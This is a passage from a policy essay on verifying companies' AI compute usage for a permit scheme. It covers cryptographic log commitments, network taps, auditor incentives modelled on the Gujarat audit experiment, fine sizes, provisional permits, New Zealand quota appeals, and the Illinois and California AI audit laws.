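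The 6 percent also may not carry over to permits, because companies building up a usage history would want to overstate their compute, not hide it. Overstatement is easier to limit in one respect, because a company can't credibly claim more chip-hours than its known chips could have run. If an auditor knows how many chips the company has, and they were idle 7 percent of the time as in the sample disclosure, the company can overstate its chip-hours by at most 7.5 percent. The limit is looser if permits depend on the number of operations, because busy chips can run at very different levels of utilization.

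An error of 6 percent would be much more harmful in a scheme that covered only one kind of work. Suppose a company spends 15 percent of its compute on training and only training earns permits. An auditor who misclassified 6 percent of the company's total compute might give it credit for 21 percent, which is 40 percent too much. The estimated accuracy is probably good enough for a cap on all compute, provided that auditors can achieve it when companies have a reason to exaggerate, but it may not be good enough for a cap on training alone.

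Crediting companies with the low end of the estimated range when their records are incomplete would reward accuracy. If every company's audit had a margin of error of 6 percent, each would get credit for 94 of every 100 units, and their shares would be the same as with full credit. A company whose poor logs led to a margin of 20 percent would get credit for only 80. Companies that expected this rule would want to keep good logs even if nobody required it.

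### Commitments made at the time

A company can make later changes to its usage log detectable by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the log on the day it writes it. A common type of fingerprint is 32 bytes long, whatever the size of the file, and reveals nothing useful about the contents of a detailed log.

The company can publish one fingerprint for each day's log instead of one for every job. It combines the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until only one is left. If the log has a million entries, the company can later prove that it contained a particular entry by showing that entry and about 20 of the other fingerprints. The rest of the log stays secret. This costs almost nothing, so a start-up could do it as easily as a large developer. The company should send the daily fingerprints to an outside body on a fixed schedule, so that it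 cannot decide years later which version of its records to present.

A commitment shows that a log existed by a certain date, and many tests of old training runs fail because they can't establish this. It doesn't show that the log was true when the company wrote it, but an auditor who looks at the log within a few weeks can compare it with the electricity meters and talk to the engineers who ran the jobs.

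Developers can also publish a fingerprint of a model and later prove that a given response came from it, using FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Anthropic says that such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing requirements, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026). In a permit audit, the auditor needs to know a model's size to calculate the operations per token, and the proofs could confirm that size for a sample of logged requests.

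Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that producing a proof took roughly 70 to 95 times as much chip time as processing the prompt. Proving one request in a thousand would add 7 to 9.5 percent to the chip time spent processing prompts. Checking a proof took 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Anthropic tested the system on a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that calculates with whole numbers. None of the 192 replies that researchers checked from the model running in the usual way matched the whole-number version's first choice at every token. A provider would therefore have to change how it runs its models or accept a looser check. The published software is a research prototype that Anthropic does not maintain.

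### Network taps

Commitments cover only what a company chooses to log. A network tap copies the data passing through a cable, so it records what goes in and out of the servers whether or not the company logs it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a complete system based on taps. Cankaya designed it for an agreement between rival states, such as the United States and China, that would suspect each other of trying to cheat and steal secrets.

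A tap sits on the link between a group of AI servers and the outside world. It fingerprints all the traffic without interpreting it, and sends only the fingerprints to the inspecting side. Both sides record when each fingerprint arrives, so neither has to trust the tap's clock. The owner of the servers keeps the traffic itself, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest listing which job each stretch of traffic belonged to.

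Later, the inspectors pick fingerprints at random and challenge the owner to produce the traffic they were made from. The owner loads it into an isolated set of computers inside its own facility. There, each side's machine checks that the traffic matches the fingerprints and the manifest, repeats the computation, and tests whether the job complied with the rules. The inspectors learn the result only if both machines produce the same one, and by default they learn nothing else. If the owner cannot produce matching traffic, it fails the challenge. If the repeated computation gives a different result, somebody has to investigate, because the cause could be a false statement or a technical fault.

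A tap is especially useful for a permit scheme because inspectors can decide later what to check. They can return to the traffic with better software, or under rules written after the tap recorded it. A tap installed in 2027 could therefore provide evidence for a permit law drafted in 2030. But the owner would have to store the traffic, or stay able to reproduce it, until the inspectors needed it.

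Cankaya's design is still a draft, but he wants the system to work with existing AI chips, take weeks or months to install, and cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent. He also expects inspectors to screen millions of jobs a day. If one job in a million produced a mismatch without any cheating, several mismatches would occur every day, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on how to tell faults from cheating. A regulator that deducted permits for every mismatch would penalize the companies that run the most jobs.

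The taps reveal more about inference than about training. Prompts and answers cross the outer link, while most of a training run's traffic passes between the chips on internal links. Cankaya doesn't tap the internal links by default, because they carry far more data and delays on them would slow the work. Lui (2026) likewise writes in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* that checking that training stays within a limit is arguably harder than checking that chips do only inference. A regulator that capped only inference, as Bornstein and Bedi propose, could probably use such records sooner than one that capped training.

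*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) focuses on capturing records that a cluster's operator cannot tamper with, so that the operator can prove it ran no undeclared jobs. It does not address which jobs a regulator should allow or whether the declared jobs comply. For permits, an auditor would still have to calculate how much compute the declared jobs used.

Cankaya argues that totals such as training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, aren't enough to catch a state that cheats on a treaty. A permit regulator needs only totals, though it has to check individual jobs to verify them. It also faces a weaker opponent, since a national regulator can question employees under oath and search offices, and doesn't have to assume that a foreign intelligence service has tampered with every chip. It could probably manage with simpler taps and fewer precautions.

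### What works with existing chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* compares six kinds of evidence, which it calls layers. Each could in principle verify compliance on its own, and using several together would make up for the weaknesses of each.

| Layer | Use with existing chips | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip, which can log its activity | Some chips have basic versions, but insecure chips may need replacing | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers whom the other side may not trust |
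| Network taps | Possible for some versions | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chip |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Possible | Inspectors need a way to predict a job's power use, and trusted computers to repeat it |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready | Success depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews with staff | Ready | Some people can lie without detection |
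| National intelligence | Already in use for other purposes | Outsiders cannot easily check the findings |

Chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But the researchers, most of them at RAND, an American research organisation, expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until they have been researched and tested much further. They studied only operations that use thousands of chips for several months, so their work is of little help in checking a small company.

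*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explores on-chip and near-chip records in more detail. Its design includes a separate "guarantee processor" in a secure enclosure, and its options range from software changes to hardware built in by the manufacturer. One example is a counter that adds up the FLOP of many chips working together. Such a counter would be the ideal record for permits because it would measure operations directly instead of deriving them from chip-hours and an assumed utilization, but it could only count operations from the day it was installed.

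The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more optimistic in tone and lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified today or in the near future. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, writes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. He says he is not an expert, but his view fits the RAND researchers' list of unsolved problems. The disagreement is partly about the standard of proof, because it is already possible to count chips and read electricity meters, but not to prove to a hostile government what every chip did.

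A company that wanted a usable history could start without new technology by logging every job, lodging a fingerprint of the log each day, keeping the meter readings and invoices, and letting an auditor interview its staff. It could add taps once suitable devices exist, and record operations on the chip when it next replaces its hardware. Its evidence would improve over time, so under the low-end rule it would receive less credit for the earlier years than for the later ones.

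### When record-keeping starts the race

Once companies expect well-documented compute use to earn them permits, they will start competing to build up a usage history, even if a permit scheme is far from certain. The years with the best evidence could therefore also be the years in which companies had the most reason to waste compute.

A legislature could try to prevent this by requiring records but barring their use in allocation. The law would base shares on years that had already ended, and the new records would show how many permits each company had to surrender. They could also help test claims about the older years. If a developer claimed 45 percent utilization for 2025, but its audited logs for 2027 showed 30 percent for similar work on the same chips, the regulator should ask how it achieved the higher figure. However, the shares would rest on old and poorly documented usage. Companies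 that grew later would also lobby to change the law, and if others expected them to succeed, the race would continue.

Auctioning the permits would completely separate record-keeping from allocation, because records would then matter only for surrender. But it would also give up grandfathering and the political support that may be the reason for choosing it. A compromise is to reward companies for keeping audited records, regardless of how much usage they show. For example, each owner might receive the same small number of permits for each year of complete logs. In Costello and Grainger's terms, this raises F, the fixed part of the allocation, and leaves θ at zero. Owners would get no more permits for logging extra chip-hours, but would lose some if a log were missing. The reward would have to cover the cost of an audit without tempting people to found companies just to collect it.

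A regulator could instead count recorded usage but cap how much growth it credits. If the cap were a doubling each year, a company that went from 100 units to 400 would get credit for 200. This works badly when the whole industry grows fast. If every company more than doubled its usage, each would get credit for exactly double its earlier usage, and the shares would be the same as the year before. A newcomer with no earlier usage would get nothing unless the rule made an exception.

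Rules meant to slow AI development can also distort the usage record. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 units of compute and use 640 for capabilities research, and one voluntarily adopts Larsen and Dean's limit of 15 percent, which cuts its research use to 150 units. If the regulator allocated permits by past research compute, that company would get 19 percent of them and its rival 81 percent. If it allocated them by all compute in use, the two would get equal shares, provided that the first company moved its chips to other work instead of leaving them idle. A regulator that wants companies to slow down before the law requires it should therefore count total usage, or fix the shares before anyone slows down.

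If a legislature has already started to discuss permits, the most practical approach seems to be to not count later usage and to give a small fixed reward for good logs. If none has, the records that companies keep for other reasons are better evidence, because nobody had a strong motive to inflate them. Companies that began VCAD now to show restraint would produce such records, which is a reason to start early even for those who reject Lifland's case for slowing AI.

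## Auditors, penalties and provisional permits

Good records are of little use if the auditor has a reason to overlook false entries, or if a company has little to lose by making them. Some claims will also turn out to be wrong after the regulator has issued permits for them, so the regulator needs a way to correct these mistakes without exceeding the cap.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor

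A regulator could audit usage claims with its own staff, but it would need engineers who can read cluster logs, and AI companies usually pay them far more than governments do. Lifland would use third-party auditors for compute disclosures, ideally with government support. In most industries, the audited company chooses and pays its third-party auditor and can replace it the next year. An auditor who exposes a false claim may therefore lose the client, and a reputation for leniency attracts other clients.

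In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose the right to work. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

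The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. For two years, 233 plants chosen at random followed new rules and the other 240 followed the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

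In 29 percent of audits under the old rules, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked unremarkable. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time, and comparisons within those firms gave similar results, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

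Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A higher fee does not stop a plant from offering a bribe, and rechecks have less effect if the plant can reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract. Random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for the work.

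A compute regulator could easily copy the central fund. If audits cost $30 million a year and the cap consisted of 17 billion permits worth $0.50 each (all invented figures), a levy of about 0.35 percent of the permits' value would pay for them. Random assignment would be harder, since few firms can do the work. If four firms were qualified and three of them also sold advice to the developer being audited, only one could do the audit. The regulator might have to bar its auditors from other work for AI companies and pay them enough to accept that.

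Rechecks would also be weaker than in Gujarat, where the colleges could measure the same chimney again ten days later. Nobody can remeasure the compute used in 2025, so a second auditor can only go through the same records. That would expose a careless or corrupt first auditor but not a well-forged log. The regulator could also plant a few known errors in an auditor's copy of the records and see whether the auditor reports them. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) that recommends this kind of test.

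### How large a fine must be

Suppose a false claim would bring a company extra permits worth V, and auditors find it with probability p. If they do, the regulator takes the extra permits back and imposes a fine F. The company expects to gain

(1 − p)V − pF,

so the false claim does not pay if

F ≥ V(1 − p)/p.

| Chance of detection | Minimum fine |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 × V |
| 10% | 9 × V |
| 20% | 4 × V |
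| 50% | V |
| 80% | 0.25 × V |

If the company could keep the extra permits after paying, the fine would have to be V/p, which is higher by V in every row.

The probability p depends on whether auditors examine the claim, notice the falsehood and report it. Suppose they examine every claim, notice a certain kind of exaggeration half the time and always report what they notice. The fine then has to equal V. If they report only half of what they notice, p falls to 25 percent and the fine has to be three times V. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant whose audit showed a violation, but that threat meant little while auditors were reporting violations as compliance.

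The probability of detection also rises with the size of the exaggeration, since outside records rarely expose small ones. If the fine is always four times the value of the false part of the claim, any exaggeration with less than a 20 percent chance of detection is still profitable on average.

Taking away the company's whole allocation deters small exaggerations better. A company that is entitled to 100 permits and claims 110 would risk losing 100 to gain 10, and it comes out ahead on average only if the chance of detection is below about 9 percent. The EPA has a similar power over refrigerant companies.

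### What limits fines

In an earlier example, a company that overstated its usage by 6 percent gained permits worth $103 million a year, or $515 million over a five-year allocation. If the chance of detection were 20 percent, the fine would have to be about $2.1 billion to deter the false claim. A large developer might be able to pay that, but a start-up cannot pay more than it owns. Courts may also reject a fine that seems out of proportion to the offence, and legislators often set a maximum. Illinois's AI safety law of 2026 limits the fine for a first violation to $1 million. A fine of that size would deter a false claim worth $103 million only if the chance of detection were above 99 percent.

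Christoph would increase penalties for repeat offences. This suits the yearly surrender of permits, because a company that cheats every year becomes a repeat offender. It suits usage histories less well, because a company may submit only one, so its most valuable false claim would receive only the penalty for a first offence.

Very large fines also make an auditor's mistakes more harmful, and small companies might give up valid claims to avoid the risk. Raising the chance of detection is often better, and an increase from 20 to 50 percent cuts the necessary fine by three quarters. Whistleblowers could help, since several employees would normally know about a forged log. But the whistleblower section of the Illinois law covers only employees who deal with the risk of serious safety incidents. A permit law would have to protect the engineers who run the clusters and the accountants who pay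 for them.

### Honest errors

An honest company's estimate will rarely match the auditor's exactly. Suppose the differences are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 3 percent (an invented figure). If the regulator fined every company whose claim was higher than the auditor's figure, half of all honest companies would be fined. If it fined only companies whose claims were more than 6 percent higher, about 2 percent of honest companies would be fined.

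Companies would soon learn to claim as much as the tolerance band allowed, so the band should apply only to the fine. A company that claims 105 units when the auditor finds 100 would receive permits for 100 and pay no fine. If it claimed 115, it would also receive permits for 100 but pay a fine based on all 15 extra units. Small overclaims that escaped the audit would still earn a company extra permits, which is a reason to audit every large claim.

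The band can be narrow for rented chip-hours, which appear on invoices, and should be wider for estimates of utilization. No band should apply to forged records. A company that alters a log has cheated even if the change adds only 1 percent to its total. A company that openly reports a range, and gets credit for the low end because its records are incomplete, has made no false claim.

### From the signed claim to the final permits

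Companies cannot stop their data centres while auditors check the claims, so the regulator would have to issue some permits before it knows the final figures. The procedure below is one possible approach, and its percentages and deadlines are invented.

1. A senior executive signs the claim, which lists the company's chips, rentals and large runs, and explains how it calculated the total.
2. The regulator checks the arithmetic and looks for hours that two companies have both claimed.
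3. It issues 75 percent of each company's permits provisionally and holds back the rest.
4. Auditors examine all large claims, any smaller ones that look suspicious, and a random sample of the others.
5. The company sees the draft findings and has 30 days to correct mistakes or supply missing records.
6. If it still disagrees, it can appeal to a body that is independent of the regulator.
7. The regulator issues the remaining permits, minus any correction.
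8. For the next five years, the regulator can claw permits back if new evidence shows that the claim was false.

Companies should be able to correct a claim without a fine until they learn whether auditors have selected it. The random sample matters because a company could otherwise find out what auditors consider suspicious and avoid it. But a small sample is a weak deterrent. If auditors pick 20 of 200 small claims and detect 80 percent of the false ones they examine, a false claim has an 8 percent chance of detection. To deter false claims, the fine would have to be 11.5 times V, which many small companies could not pay.

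The permits the regulator holds back can serve as security. Suppose a company is entitled to 100 permits but claims 110. It receives 82.5 at first, and the regulator keeps 27.5. If the audit exposes the false claim, the regulator can cancel the 10 false permits and keep the other 17.5 as a penalty. That equals a fine of 1.75 times V, which the regulator can collect even if the company has no cash. A larger holdback would provide more security but leave honest companies short of permits. If the audits and appeals take less than nine months, the regulator can avoid this shortage by holding back the permits meant for the last quarter of the year.

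### Permits that the company has already sold

Suppose the same company received all 110 permits, used 70 and sold 40 to a start-up before the regulator discovered that the company was entitled to only 100. The regulator could cancel 10 of the start-up's permits, but then the start-up would bear the loss despite having done nothing wrong. Honest sellers would lose money too, because buyers who expected the regulator to cancel 5 percent of permits would pay about 5 percent less for them.

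A better rule would let the start-up keep its permits and make the seller replace the 10 it should not have had. The seller could buy them on the market, or the regulator could deduct them from the seller's allocation next year. Cancelling the replacements would offset the extra permits. But if the price had fallen from 8 to 5 since the sale, the seller would still profit by 3 on each permit, so the regulator should also charge the seller the difference whenever the price has fallen.

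A bankrupt seller may have nothing to surrender. The regulator could then cancel 10 permits from a reserve. The regulator should not protect buyers that knew about the false claim or share an owner with the seller. Otherwise, a company could sell its doubtful permits to a subsidiary and close the business that had made the claim.

### Appeals over catch history in New Zealand

New Zealand introduced tradable fishing quotas in 1986 and based most of them on past catches. Lock and Leslie (2007), in *New Zealand's Quota Management System*, describe how disputes over those catches delayed the scheme and increased the amount of quota.

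For inshore fish, owners could choose the best of three fishing seasons between 1981 and 1984. Regional committees checked the catches and made allowances for seasons when an owner had a good reason not to fish. The government then gave each owner two figures. The provisional maximum came from the owner's catch history, and the guaranteed minimum was what would remain if the government cut every catch history by the same proportion to fit the allowable catch. So many owners asked for a review that processing the requests took eight months, and the government postponed the scheme by a year.

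For 21 species, the provisional maximums added up to more than the allowable catch. The government paid NZ$42.4 million to buy back 15,700 tonnes of quota and made further cuts without compensation, though no owner's quota fell below the guaranteed minimum.

Owners could also appeal to a three-member Quota Appeal Authority, which heard more than 2,000 appeals. About 1,000 of these led to more quota and 100 to less. The process took three to four years for most species, and some appeals lasted into the mid-1990s. At first, each quota was a right to catch a fixed number of tonnes, so a successful appeal added to the total. Lock and Leslie report that quota holdings ended up 10 percent above the original limits on average, and 36 percent above them for snapper. They give the same two percentages, from the same source, for how far catches had exceeded the limits before the scheme began, so one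 pair may be a mistake. But appeals led to about ten times as many increases as reductions, so they almost certainly raised the total.

In 1990, New Zealand redefined fishing quotas as percentages of the allowable catch. If compute permits worked this way, a successful appeal would reduce every other company's allocation instead of raising the total. The cap would hold, but no company would know its final allocation until the last appeal was over.

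A reserve within the cap would avoid both problems. Suppose the cap is 1,000 units, companies with 60 percent of the permits appeal, half of those appeals succeed, and each success raises an allocation by 15 percent on average. The increases would then total about 45 units. The regulator might hold back 60 in case its estimate was too low. If successful appeals called for 80 units, each winner would get three quarters of its increase. If they called for only 30, the regulator would share the other 30 among all permit holders.

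Clear rules can also keep the number of appeals down. When New Zealand added rock lobster to the scheme three years later, it tightened the criteria and the appeal process. It finished the lobster appeals before some from the first round.

### The Illinois and California laws

In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records a 110 to 0 vote for the bill in the state's House of Representatives. Yearly audits start in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. California and New York have similar safety laws but do not require audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

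Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors check whether a company has published and followed a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and whether its internal controls work. The requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The auditors do not add up a company's compute. A developer has to know whether a model took more than 10²⁶ operations, but that figure leaves out most inference and does not show how much compute the company used in a given year.

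The developer chooses and pays its auditor, as plants did in Gujarat before the experiment. The law forbids either side from having a financial interest in the other and forbids payments that depend on the result. But a developer that dislikes an auditor's report can still hire someone else the next year. The state already charges large developers for the cost of administering the law, and a permit scheme could use a similar charge to pay auditors from a central fund. From 2027, privately held developers must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of them, which could help a permit regulator find companies with the same owner.

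California's AB 1405, enacted in September 2026 and summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates AI auditors. The state must set up a public register by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may offer or conduct the AI audits the law covers. They may not audit a company in which they have an interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules. California also enacted SB 813, which sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, according to CIO Dive.

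An earlier version of AB 1405 would have made auditors wait 12 months after auditing a company before taking a job there. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the company afterwards therefore still has a reason to be lenient.

Neither state's law provides for an audit of past usage for permits. A permit regulator could recruit from California's register, but it would need different skills from those Illinois requires. The Illinois law calls for experience with experts in frontier model safety, who may know little about electricity meters or cloud invoices.

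### Secrecy and access

The Illinois law gives auditors access to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. In return, the developer may make them work on its premises, restrict their notes and forbid them to copy anything. These limits would make it hard for a second auditor to recheck a usage claim. The regulator could require the developer to keep the audited files and submit a cryptographic fingerprint of them, so that a second auditor could confirm that the files were unchanged and check them on the premises.

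Auditors would also need to be allowed to take away totals and the notes that explain them. Illinois officials receive a redacted copy of the audit report, which may be enough to judge whether a safety plan is in order, but a permit regulator needs every company's full figure to divide the cap. To protect those figures, a permit law could copy another part of the Illinois law, which exempts auditors' working papers that reach state officials from freedom of information requests.

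### Audits from other countries

A developer with data centres in several countries might have to prove the same usage to several regulators. Christoph suggests that groups of countries recognise one another's audits, which would save responsible developers some of this work. Within the United States, Illinois can similarly accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own if the federal law requires substantially equivalent audits. A developer that chooses this route and breaks the federal rules also violates the Illinois law.

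Recognising another country's audits is riskier when countries divide an international cap by past usage. A government whose auditors accept inflated claims would gain permits for its own companies, just as lenient auditors in Gujarat gained clients. Countries could reduce the risk by accepting only the basic facts in each other's audits, such as how many chips a site had and when they were running. Each regulator would then apply the same rules for turning those facts into permits.

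Teams from several countries could also repeat a random fifth of the audits, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. A country whose figures were repeatedly too high by more than the tolerance band would lose recognition. Rival governments might refuse to let such teams into their data centres. Other governments would then have to rely on chip sales, satellite images and intelligence.
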